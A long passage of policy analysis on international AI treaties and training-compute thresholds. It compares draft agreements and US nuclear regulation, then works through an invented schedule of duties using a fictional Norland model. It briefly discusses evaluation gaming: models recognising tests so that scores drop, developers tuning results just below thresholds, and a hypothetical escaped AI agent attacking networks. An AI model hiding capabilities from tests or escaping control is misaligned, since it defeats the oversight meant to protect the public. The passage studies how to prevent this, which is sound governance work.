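| Who decides | Safety institutes judge the risk, and states enforce a pause | US and Chinese inspectors approve each run. The technical body can order a pause |
| Appeal | No provision | None for developers in the article on training. States can take disputes to the Executive Council |
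| End of a pause | No stated condition | When the technical body deems the run safe |
| Exit from the treaty | No provision | 12 months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its larger chip clusters |

The MIRI figures are very low by current standards. The EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, and apart from special exemptions, nobody could legally train a new model that reaches that threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not modify them heavily.

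The draft would let small users keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. It allows this because 16 of these chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, although they would reach 10^22 in about a week. Larger clusters would have to move into facilities that inspectors can visit.

The band gives a hundredfold margin, but better algorithms would reduce it. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model that takes 10^24 operations today would fall below the band in just over four years. A developer could then train it without telling anyone. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced about two years' worth of such progress at once.

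The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. This is its most intrusive provision, but without it the compute limits would soon become ineffective. The head of the technical body can also tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council, both approve it.

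### One training run under both drafts

Suppose a French company plans a run of 5 × 10^23 operations. The run would take about 29 days on 500 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Suppose also that the safety institutes have set the conditional treaty's threshold at 10^23.

| Stage | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The French institute approves a timetable for tests. The provisions do not require permission to start | France reports the run. A US and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing |
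| Day 10: the company wants to switch to a new training method | No specific rule | It may do so only if the method is on the approved list and the technical body has allowed the change |
| Day 15: the model gives novices worrying help with laboratory work, but the tests are inconclusive | The institute can demand a safety case. France must pause the run only if the institute finds the risk unacceptable | The technical body can pause the run at once |
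| Day 29: the company plans post-training of 2 × 10^23 operations | More tests | Banned |
| The next model needs 2 × 10^24 operations | Allowed unless the institute finds the risk unacceptable | Banned |

The MIRI draft puts the burden of proof on the company before training starts. If the inspectors are unsure or do nothing, the run cannot begin. That avoids the conditional treaty's problem with doubtful cases, but it gives two governments a veto over a French company that competes with their own companies, without requiring them to give reasons or answer by a deadline. By contrast, a country that shares a river with its neighbour can delay the neighbour's dam but cannot forbid it.

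Stopping a run is harder if one of those two governments objects. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, including, on a plain reading, an order to pause. The Executive Council also needs both countries' agreement to inspect a suspicious site or to find a violation. If the run on day 15 were American, the US government could cancel the pause and then block any finding that it had broken the treaty.

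The draft lets any party act on its own if there is credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence in breach of the rules. These "protective actions" include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. States should normally try sanctions and similar measures first. The Council reviews an action only afterwards, and would again need consensus to find it improper.

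These powers allow enforcement without a violator's cooperation, which the conditional treaty does not. They are also extremely dangerous when the suspected state has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly would deter violations and make misuse of the powers less likely. But disputed intelligence about a training run could still become grounds for an attack, and the suspected state might not accept the treaty's ban on retaliation.

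The monitored band has only one level of obligation. A run just above 10^22 operations needs the same report and approval as one just below 10^24, although the second uses almost a hundred times as much compute. A version with more steps could require notice at the bottom of the band, outside tests in the middle and approval near the top. Inspectors would have far fewer routine cases to review, but they would get less information about small runs that use efficient new methods.

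### The US-China channel

The United States and China, the two countries at the centre of the MIRI draft, took a small step towards cooperation on AI in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

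A communication channel lets one government quickly warn another, for example, that an escaped AI agent is attacking a network and that its own military is not responsible. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But neither government is obliged to use the channel, and regular dialogue does not require them to talk before a risky training run.

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical six-stage path to their agreement. In the second stage, the two countries would have secure channels between senior officials and would give each other advance notice of major training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. Advance notice would be the natural next duty to add because it reveals far less than an inspection and would require the two governments to agree on a numerical threshold.

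### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 includes the United States and China, whose leaders did not endorse the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

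The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a plan that starts from the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The plan has four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

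The principle resembles a red line, but the announcement includes no test for when humans have lost control and no earlier threshold. Stepping in could mean a hold or a pause, but Burnham did not say who would order one or when. The table below compares the proposal with the other texts, using only the reported contents of the two governments' announcements.

| Duty | Venice statement | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft | US-China channel | Manchester Compact |
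|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Yes, including incidents | Partly: cloud companies report customers' compute | Yes, before training | A means of giving notice, but no reported duty | Yes, on risks and incidents |
| Enhanced testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the technical body requires it | No | No |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hold | Yes, until there is a safety case | No separate rule on release | No separate rule in the training article | No | No |
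| Pause | Optional for states | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consultation | No duty before proceeding | No | Goes further: US and Chinese approval | Dialogue, but no reported duty before proceeding | No |

Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These standards could supply the missing thresholds. Britain has also offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries. If more governments could test models themselves, the conditional treaty's reliance on each country's own institute would be less of a weakness.

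The G20's most recent AI agreement suggests that binding duties will be hard to get. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), from a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, covers industry, productivity and jobs, and members support its objectives voluntarily. A safety compact in the same form could still set common procedures for reporting and review, but it would not require any government to hold back a model.

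A serious incident might change what governments will accept. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommends preparing for one. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they want mandatory incident reporting in place before any treaty. Burnham pointed to a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools appeared to have enabled. Governments that wait for a worse attack would have to negotiate thresholds, inspection rights and the power to order a pause while the emergency was under way.

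## Automatic or discretionary: who declares that a threshold has been crossed

Even if governments agree on thresholds before an emergency, someone must still establish that a model has crossed one and that a duty now applies. The trigger can be automatic or discretionary, and economists have long debated a similar choice between rules and discretion in government policy. Supporters of rules argue that officials who can wait until the last moment tend to avoid acting, and that everyone expects this. Supporters of discretion reply that measurements are unreliable and that no rule can list every danger. US nuclear regulators combine the two and keep a public record of when and why they depart from their rules.

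### Why a promise to act may have to bind in advance

The argument for automatic triggers has three premises:

1. When a costly duty falls due, whoever decides will be tempted to delay it.
2. The developers or states concerned expect this and take more risk as a result.
3. Only a duty that binds in advance can change what they expect.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose, using invented figures, that building there is worth $30 million to the owners, that a flood is certain and would cost them $80 million, and that levees would cost the government $50 million. Once the houses are built, levees cost less than the flood damage would, so the government builds the levees. The owners foresee this and build, which leaves society $20 million worse off than if nobody had built. If they were sure the government would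 not build levees, they would expect to lose $50 million and would build elsewhere.

The government makes the best available choice once the houses are built, so better officials would not solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that their case against discretion does not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil". The argument helped earn them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies it to financial regulation.

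On the flood plain, officials with discretion can refuse to build the levees, but they can't make the owners believe beforehand that they will refuse. Earlier reasoning overlooked this problem. As Fischer (1988) recounts, discretion had previously seemed at least as good as any rule, because officials could always choose to do what the rule would have required.

In Kydland and Prescott's mathematics, an official who decides late leaves out one effect:

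effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices × effect of those choices on society

If either factor is zero, deciding late does no harm. A firm duty to hold back dangerous models is therefore most valuable if it leads developers to prepare safeguards before training, or discourages them from building a business on a model that may not pass. It has no deterrent effect if the developer did not expect the dangerous ability.

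Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, treat closure as a game between a bank and its regulator, in which a threat to close the bank matters only if the regulator would carry it out. *Too many to fail*, a Bank of England paper, describes why banks might not believe such a threat. A regulator can let healthy banks take over a single failed one, but it rescues banks when many fail together. Banks therefore make similar loans so that they will fail at the same time, and crises become more frequent. AI developers could benefit from the same leniency without planning it. Amodei puts the gap between the leading US companies at no more than a few months, so several could reach a threshold almost together. A regulator willing to hold one model might not be willing to hold the whole industry's models.

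### How the premises fare in practice

Plenty of evidence shows that decision-makers delay. US bank supervisors practised forbearance in the 1980s and again in 2008, EU finance ministers let the procedures against France and Germany stall in 2003, and fishing states set mackerel quotas far above the scientific advice for years. In each case, the decision-makers would have borne some of the losses from acting, either in goodwill or in income.

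A decision-maker who bears little of that burden may act too soon instead. The US Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. Kydland and Prescott's argument is about officials who are too lenient, but a published automatic trigger would also have protected Anthropic by letting it show that it had not crossed the threshold.

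The second premise has less evidence. FDIC officials said that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the statutory thresholds, which suggests that a firm rule changes behaviour. Nobody has measured whether AI developers take more risk because they expect lenient treatment. Competition alone might lead them to take just as much risk, and Anthropic cited competition, not the prospect of leniency, when it withdrew its promise to pause.

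That withdrawal supports the third premise, since a promise hardly binds a company that can rewrite it. Statutes bind more effectively. US supervisors facing a legal deadline closed most critically undercapitalized banks on time. The EU's reverse vote bound the ministers, but the Commission could still recommend no fine, and did so in 2016. A rule can also bind the decider without being a good rule. Prompt closure of US banks, for example, did not clearly reduce the insurance fund's losses.

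A binding promise can still allow leniency in some cases. Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, model an economy in which businesses borrow from banks against collateral such as land. Taxpayers insure the depositors and receive premiums while the collateral keeps its value. If its value collapses, the regulator can close the banks, which destroys productive projects, or keep them open at the taxpayers' expense (forbearance). Forbearance is best if the collapse was very unlikely beforehand, because the premiums from good times then cover its cost. If the collapse was likely, the premiums fall short and prompt closure is best.

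Both sides of the debate can cite this result. It supports forbearance in some cases, but everyone in the model agrees on the terms before the collapse, so the leniency is part of the rule. An AI agreement could similarly specify in advance which surprises excuse a party from a duty. The analogy is limited, however, because the collapse in the model harms no one outside the arrangement. A sudden jump in an AI system's ability to attack computers could harm people who never agreed to the terms, and its suddenness is a reason for more caution.

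Strict rules can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Schilling's *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* finds that if a regulator tolerates fewer withdrawals before stepping in, depositors may rush to withdraw their money before it intervenes. Similarly, a developer that knows a certain test result will trigger a hold could publish its model's weights before anyone runs the test.

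### The argument for discretion

People who favour discretion argue that the measurements behind automatic triggers arrive late and contain errors, that developers can manipulate them, and that they miss new dangers.

Bank capital is the best example of a measurement that comes late, but supervisors often failed to act on earlier warnings even when they were free to do so. Late measurements are therefore as much a reason to add earlier triggers as to rely on judgement.

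Errors are a stronger objection in AI. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts were split on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold, meaning an estimated probability and severity of harm, should face a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. Their average rating was 0.00, mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. They were more willing to accept a pause that doesn't depend on such an estimate. The average was 0.83 for pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate protections, and 1.27 for pausing when a model crosses a red line. But they disagreed more about using capability thresholds to decide on a pause than about almost any other statement in the survey.

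The point about new dangers is hard to answer, because a schedule built around pathogens and cyberattacks does not cover a danger that nobody has thought of. No published rule covered the jailbreak of Fable 5. This is a reason to let a regulator do more than the schedule requires, but not to let it do less when a listed threshold is crossed. The only reason to allow less is that an automatic duty will sometimes fall on a safe model.

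### How a developer can stay below a threshold

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The surveyed experts agreed that this applies to AI thresholds (1.20), and a participant in the accompanying public consultation complained of "the ease of gameability of compute thresholds". A developer could plan a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's figure, then improve the model by letting it reason for longer when people use it.

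Capability tests give a developer more ways to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed. It can choose a weak test set-up, stop testing before the results become inconvenient, or redefine the threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic did the last of these twice in 2026, though perhaps for good reasons.

Discretion doesn't prevent this, because whoever decides usually relies on the same tests. Discretion also gives the developer someone to persuade. Of the survey's 98 statements, experts agreed second most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also worried that companies would downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

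Some countermeasures work with both automatic and discretionary triggers. Outside testers can choose the test set-up and keep the questions secret. A schedule can combine indicators that are hard to manipulate all at once, such as compute, test scores and observed behaviour. It can also treat a missing result as a crossed threshold, so that a developer gains nothing by not testing.

### What a false alarm costs

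An invented example makes it possible to weigh errors against delay. Suppose that 5 percent of models at some stage are dangerous. A test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones. The models it flags then take a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently. If p is the probability of danger before a test, the probability after a positive result is:

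0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

For 1,000 models, this gives:

| Stage | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Flagged twice | 40.5 | 38 | 52% |

The test catches nine in ten dangerous models, but about four in five models with a single positive result are safe. Safe models are so much more common that even a modest rate of false positives accounts for most of the alarms. The FDIC's list of problem banks would have had the same weakness if used as a trigger.

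Now suppose a six-month hold costs $200 million and prevents $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. After one positive result, the hold prevents an expected $96 million of harm, less than half its cost. After two, it prevents an expected $258 million and is worth imposing.

A second test after the first alarm can show which models to hold. About a third of the flagged models will fail it, and holding each of those saves $58 million on average, so the test is worth about $19 million per flagged model. If the test costs $2 million and takes two weeks, holding the model during that time would add about $15 million, and the $17 million total would still be less than the test is worth. Notification, enhanced testing and a short standstill can therefore follow the first result automatically, while a long hold should wait for the second.

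Waiting spares 152 safe models a needless hold but raises the number of dangerous models that are not held from 5 to 9.5. If the possible harm is large enough, the additional missed models outweigh the benefit of avoiding needless holds. The next table shows how large the harm must be before the $200 million hold is worthwhile.

| Evidence so far | Harm that justifies the hold |
|---|---|
| Two positive results | More than about $390 million |
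| One positive result | More than about $1 billion |
| No test yet | More than $4 billion |
| One negative result | More than about $31 billion |

If a dangerous model could cause $10 billion of damage, a developer should withhold it from the start and release it only after a clean test. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as does the Venice statement, which calls for a safety case. By the same arithmetic, even a clean test would not justify release if the model could cause a catastrophe that kills millions, and the question becomes whether the 5 percent figure is close to right.

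The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If 20 percent of the models were dangerous to begin with, one positive result would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 53 percent. A hold could then follow the first positive test of a model that had already raised concern on other grounds. If the second test repeats the first one's mistakes, a second positive result adds no information. Two tests are unlikely to be independent if they come from the same laboratory and use similar questions, or if the model can recognise both as tests. The second test should therefore come from different people using a different method.

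### Who could make the declaration

Five kinds of decider appear in the cases, and each has reasons to get the answer wrong.

| Decider | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Learns of a problem first and can act within hours | Pays for the duty and usually writes the threshold |
| A national regulator | Can compel the developer to act | Relies on the developer's information, and may favour or punish particular companies |
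| An expert panel | Has technical skill and no product to sell | Usually has no power to impose anything |
| An international body | Can apply one measure to every country | Needs members to grant access and carry out its decisions |
| Other states | Have a motive to look for breaches | May want to slow a rival, whatever the evidence |

OpenAI acted within hours of concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, faster than any outside body could have, but it took much longer to disclose that it had resumed training. A schedule could let a developer declare on its own that a threshold has been crossed, but require someone else to confirm any finding that it has not.

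The surveyed experts also doubted that companies should be left in charge. They strongly opposed letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). To verify whether a system had exceeded a threshold, they favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and companies (0.79). The survey statement they agreed with most was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

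Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33. The survey took place before most of the events in the AI cases here, and many of those invited did not respond, so these figures indicate opinion at the time but do not settle who should decide.

Assigning the measurement to experts solves only part of the problem. Governments can disregard ICES's advice on fish stocks, and the European Commission can disregard an alert from its scientific panel. An expert finding has more effect if it automatically triggers a duty, but the experts then need protection, because the developers and governments bound by that duty will put pressure on them.

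An international body could offer some of that protection, but only if its members can't veto findings about themselves. Letting other states declare that a threshold has been crossed avoids the veto, but it also lets a state act on a belief it doesn't have to prove, as snapback did. Other states are better placed to demand a test than to declare its result.

### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

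The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which supervises US reactors, makes most of its escalation automatic and allows exceptions under strict conditions. It introduced its current system in 2000. GAO (1997) had examined three power plants at the request of lawmakers concerned that some plants had declined seriously despite the NRC's oversight.

Inspectors rate each safety problem they find as green, white, yellow or red, from very low to high significance. Operators also report performance indicators every quarter, which are rated using the same four colours. A table called the action matrix then puts each reactor in one of five columns. The version below comes from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual that officials follow.

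| Column | What puts a reactor there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Standard inspections |
| 2 | White results | The operator analyses the causes, and the NRC inspects its work |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection, including whether poor safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | The widest inspection, an outside review of safety culture, a meeting with the Commission's members and a letter recording the operator's commitments |
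| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | The reactor may not operate |

The colours determine whether an operator falls in one of the first four columns, though rating an inspection finding can itself involve judgement. In column 4, the letter is mandatory, and officials must consider stronger steps, including a shutdown order, but need not take them. The NRC places an operator in column 5 based on its judgement of the operator as a whole. US banking law does roughly the reverse, leaving many intermediate measures to the supervisor but nearly always requiring closure at the end. Supervisors can be fairly confident that a bank with almost no capital is failing. Because AI tests are so unreliable, the NRC's approach, which makes inspection automatic but leaves shutdown to officials' judgement, is the better model for most thresholds, except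 where the possible harm is large enough to justify a hold on the first alarm.

A reactor stays in its column until it passes the required inspection, even if the indicator that put it there has returned to green. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that retrained a model to score just below the threshold would keep its duties until it also showed that it had dealt with the cause.

The manual also rewards operators for finding their own faults. If an operator finds a white-level problem itself, the reactor stays in column 1, but the operator must still analyse the cause and the NRC checks the analysis. This weakens the incentive to avoid looking for problems, which is one of the easiest ways to game a threshold. An AI schedule could waive the lightest extra duties for a developer that promptly reports a minor failure.

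Officials who want to depart from the matrix must first write down the problem, the response the matrix requires, the alternative they propose and their reasons. The head of the reactor office must agree, and the NRC's top staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, must approve. The Executive Director then informs the Commission. The NRC publishes the signed memorandum after telling the operator, and staff must consider whether the exception shows a need to change the manual.

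The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 exceptions between 2000 and March 2021, including renewals. Seventeen increased oversight and six reduced it. Many of the increases dealt with problems that the matrix did not cover well, such as contaminated groundwater at Indian Point and a chemical reaction degrading concrete at Seabrook. In 2006 the NRC reduced oversight at Waterford, where a red indicator would have required the widest inspection. It kept to the ordinary response because it judged the actual risk very low.

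Several exceptions led the NRC to change the rule. It had repeatedly needed special permission to watch recovering plants more closely, so it revised the manual to allow extra oversight for a year after the original findings were resolved. The manual now allows up to two years. In 2015 the NRC used an exception to put the Monticello plant in column 2 when the rules called for column 4. The manual now says exceptions should change only the response to a reactor's column, not the column itself, so leniency no longer changes the rating.

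The procedure has weaknesses. The agency approves its own exceptions, and outsiders usually learn of them afterwards, which would be too late to object to the release of an AI model's weights. Officials also renewed the Indian Point exception three times. An AI regulator could publish its reasons for a waiver before the waiver takes effect. It could also, as in US banking law, make the waiver expire unless someone with a separate interest in the outcome agrees to renew it.

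Controlling exceptions achieves little if the developer or regulator can move the threshold. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious. They also suggest making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by delaying changes for two years. A two-year delay would be far too long for AI, where a threshold can go out of date within months. A rule that a relaxed threshold never applies to a model already in training would preserve most of the benefit, because nobody could raise the threshold for a model about to reach it.

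## Building a schedule of duties between states

AI developers have already written thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, and states could borrow much of the wording for a schedule of duties. They would have to add a test that every party accepts, a body that declares when a threshold has been crossed, protection for secrets, and legal power for governments to order a hold, none of which a company can supply. They would also have to calculate how far below the red line the duties begin.

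### What developers' tiers can lend

The definitions are the easiest part to borrow. The three large developers' biological thresholds are similar enough to merge, and their specialists have applied them to real models. The parties could also reuse many of the developers' tests once they agreed on a common way to run them.

Their practice of applying safeguards when tests can't rule out a danger is also worth copying. A treaty could require states to treat an inconclusive result as a crossed threshold. Without that rule, a government under pressure from its own industry could leave a result inconclusive for months.

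An agreement between states should not let each state declare for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, because a state has as much reason as a company to find that its best model is still below it. Nor should it let a state redefine its own thresholds, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, because that state would hardly be bound. None of the three company policies creates a duty to a foreign government.

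All three developers also make some safeguards depend on what their competitors do. Between states, such a clause would let each government use the other's conduct as an excuse for neglecting its own duties. A treaty could include a narrower clause that lets a party suspend its duties only after an independent finding that another party has breached its own.

### What states would have to add

Two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or set different tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by researchers in Beijing, recommends that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only later try to recognise each other's results. For duties to apply automatically, the parties would also have to agree on the tasks, the computing budget, the tools and the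 number of agents, since a team of agents can score several times as high as a single agent.

The same report recommends that evaluators assess what a model can do separately from the risk that remains after safeguards, and a schedule of duties needs both findings.

A standing panel of experts from several countries could confirm disputed results and declare when the more serious thresholds have been crossed. Members from the developer's country would not take part in that developer's case. To protect secrets, the panel could confirm a score to the other governments without giving them the model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly describes verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, including the results of evaluations.

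Few countries have shown that they can order a hold. The World Internet Conference report compares 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Five had stable arrangements for controlling AI deployment, a rating that requires a record of suspending, withdrawing or restricting a system. Six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and seven for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

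Even five may be too many for this purpose, because a data protection authority's action against a consumer product can count towards the rating without proving that the government could stop an advanced model for safety reasons. But researchers may also have missed powers that a government has never publicised. A treaty should require each party to pass a law authorising holds before it joins, and to rehearse using it.

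States can adopt these duties in stages. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei considers bans on narrow and obviously dangerous uses the most feasible agreements to reach with authoritarian governments, tests before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

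### How far below the line the duties must begin

The margin has to cover the time a duty takes. If a capability doubles every D months and the duty takes T months, the threshold can be no higher than:

threshold = red line × 2^(−T/D)

If a model's capability doubles every four months, and review and consultation take six months, capability can double one and a half times before the talks end. Since 2^(−1.5) is about 0.35, the warning threshold must be set at about 35 percent of the red line.

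The four-month figure, which Fudan University attributes to Anthropic, is the doubling time for a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A blog post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, gives seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

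The margin must also cover the time between tests, because a model that falls just below the threshold on one test may cross it the next day. The last column assumes tests two months apart.

| Doubling time | Threshold if the duties take 6 months | Threshold with tests 2 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 24% of the line | 15% |
| 4 months | 35% | 25% |
| 5 months | 44% | 33% |
| 7 months | 55% | 45% |

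Assuming a short doubling time is safer. If the parties assume seven months and the true figure is four, a threshold at 55 percent leaves about three and a half months for duties that take six months.

Measurement error can exceed the entire gap between a warning threshold and a red line. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about six and a half times the bottom, equivalent to almost 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the warning threshold were 14 hours and the red line 40, the model could have been well below the threshold or already past the red line.

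One remedy is to compare the top of the interval, rather than the central estimate, with the threshold. This would overstate the danger of many models, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests, since a narrower interval would delay their duties.

These percentages make sense only for a measure that grows by doubling. For other measures, the parties can state the margin in months. The forum post *AI breakout time* proposes a similar margin, modelled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The post suggests setting the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities.

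The post argues for such a long period partly because each model helps to build the next, so progress speeds up near the line. That is a sound objection to a fixed margin. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a threshold at 35 percent of the line would leave three months instead of six. But at today's doubling time of four months, a two-year margin would put the limit at 1.6 percent of the line. The post therefore suggests destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. States would find this much harder to agree on than duties for future models.

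According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The parties could therefore agree on a formula for the thresholds and recalculate them every few months without renegotiating the treaty.

### Ordering the duties

The six duties, from least to most burdensome, are notification, enhanced testing, independent review, consultation, a hold and a pause. The order by speed is different, because a government can impose a hold within a day, while reviewers need weeks or months and consultation can last as long as the treaty allows. Most of the less burdensome duties are also easy to reverse.

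The less burdensome duties take longer to have an effect, so they should start early and automatically. The more burdensome ones take effect quickly, so they can wait until the model is nearer the red line and the evidence is better. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so above the first threshold a developer should have to complete the independent review before publishing them.

### An illustrative schedule

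This invented schedule uses a joint test of how well a model can attack protected computer systems. The red line is a score of 100, and scores double every four months. Each score is the top of the test's interval. Developers test their most capable model, including models still in training, every three months until it reaches 15, then monthly.

| Trigger | Duty | Decider | Deadline | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
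| Score of 15 | Notification | Automatic | 3 days to tell the government, which has 7 more to tell the other parties | Complete when sent |
| Score of 15 | Enhanced testing: a joint test every month | Automatic | First test within 30 days | Below 10 in two joint tests |
| Score of 30, or a missing result | Independent review | Automatic | Report within 90 days | Reviewers confirm that the developer has repaired any faults |
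| Review report, or its deadline | Consultation, with a standstill on release | Automatic | 90 days | Lapses on day 90, or earlier by agreement |
| Score of 60 in two different tests, or inadequate safeguards | Hold | Panel declares, government must order | 48 hours | Safeguards pass two tests, or the score falls below 40. The panel must renew the hold every 90 days, with reasons |
| Score of 70 in two different tests, or a missing result after a hold | Pause on training | Panel declares, unless two-thirds of the other parties vote against | 10 days | Below 50 in two tests, or the panel accepts a training plan that will not raise the score |

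The formula gives a threshold of 30 when tests are one month apart and review and consultation take six months. The threshold of 15 is one doubling lower. A model that scores just under 15 will score about 25 at its next test three months later, which is still below 30. A model that scores 60 is about three months from the red line, and one that scores 70 is about two months from it.

A hold or pause normally needs a second test by a different team using a different method, because a single alarm is often false. The reverse vote prevents a deadlock from cancelling the pause.

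### One model on the schedule

A company in the invented country of Norland is developing a model called Tern. On 10 January 2028 Tern scores 16. The company tells its government by 13 January, the government tells the other parties by 20 January, and monthly joint tests begin.

On 10 May Tern scores 32, which starts the independent review. The company objects that its own test, with a single agent, gave only 27. Under the treaty the higher result stands while a second team checks it, so the dispute does not delay the review. On 24 May the second team gets 34. If it had found a score below 30, the company would have lost two weeks of staff time.

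The reviewers report on 8 August. They find some faults in the safeguards, but none serious enough for a hold. Consultation begins, and the company cannot release Tern before 6 November. On 10 September the score reaches 64. A second team gets 67 on 24 September, and the panel declares that a hold is due. Norland has until 26 September to order it.

Norland refuses, saying that the test results are exaggerated and that its rivals want to slow its leading company. The company releases Tern on 1 October. The other parties can't compel Norland, but they can use measures agreed in advance. They bar Tern from their markets and data centres, stop selling training chips to Norland and withhold their confidential reports from it. Fishing states similarly closed their ports to Russian vessels that exceeded a mackerel limit.

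In October Norland blocks the next joint test. The missing result counts as a crossing, so the panel declares a pause, which Norland also ignores. If the current trend continues, its company will reach the red line around 27 November, two months after the first refusal. The other states' measures would have to persuade Norland to comply by then.

If such pressure usually took five months to work, the threshold for review would have to fall from 30 to about 18. And if Norland had a large market and its own chip industry, perhaps no margin would be long enough. The other parties would still have an agreed finding and two months' warning, which they could use to strengthen their own defences.

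### Why the exit point should be lower

A model close to a threshold may score above it one month and below it the next without changing. If a model's true score is 14.5 and test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 37 percent of tests would give 15 or more. If 15 were also the exit point, enhanced testing would start and stop several times a year. With the exit point at 10, only about one test in 740 would give a low enough score, and the schedule requires two such scores before enhanced testing ends.

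The gap also discourages manipulation. A developer could easily retrain a model to score 14 and restore the lost ability later, but getting the score below 10 would take a much larger change. A score may also fall only because the model has recognised the test, so the panel should ask what caused the drop. The World Internet Conference report recommends retesting after corrective action but sets no exit point.

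A finished model seldom loses an ability on its own, so better safeguards would probably end most holds. They can't end a pause close to the red line, because the line applies regardless of safeguards. To end that pause, the developer must reduce the dangerous capability or show that further training won't increase it.

A lower exit threshold keeps some safe models under duties for longer. The extra time is a small burden when the duty is monthly testing but a large one when it is a hold, so the panel must give reasons each time it renews a hold.

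### A jump past several thresholds

Scores might jump from 12 to 65 with a single new model, in which case the duties should apply together. The company would notify its government, reviewers would start work, and a second team would test the model within two weeks. In the meantime, a score more than double the previous one should trigger a short automatic hold, because such a jump means that either the test or the margin below the red line is wrong.

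No schedule based on test scores can help if a model goes from below 15 to above 100 between tests, a jump equal to about 11 months of progress. Testing during training makes such a jump less likely, and advance notice of unusually large runs or new training methods would give reviewers time to prepare. If crossing a red line would be catastrophic, approval might be needed before training, as in MIRI's draft, even though this is much more intrusive.

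### Secret development

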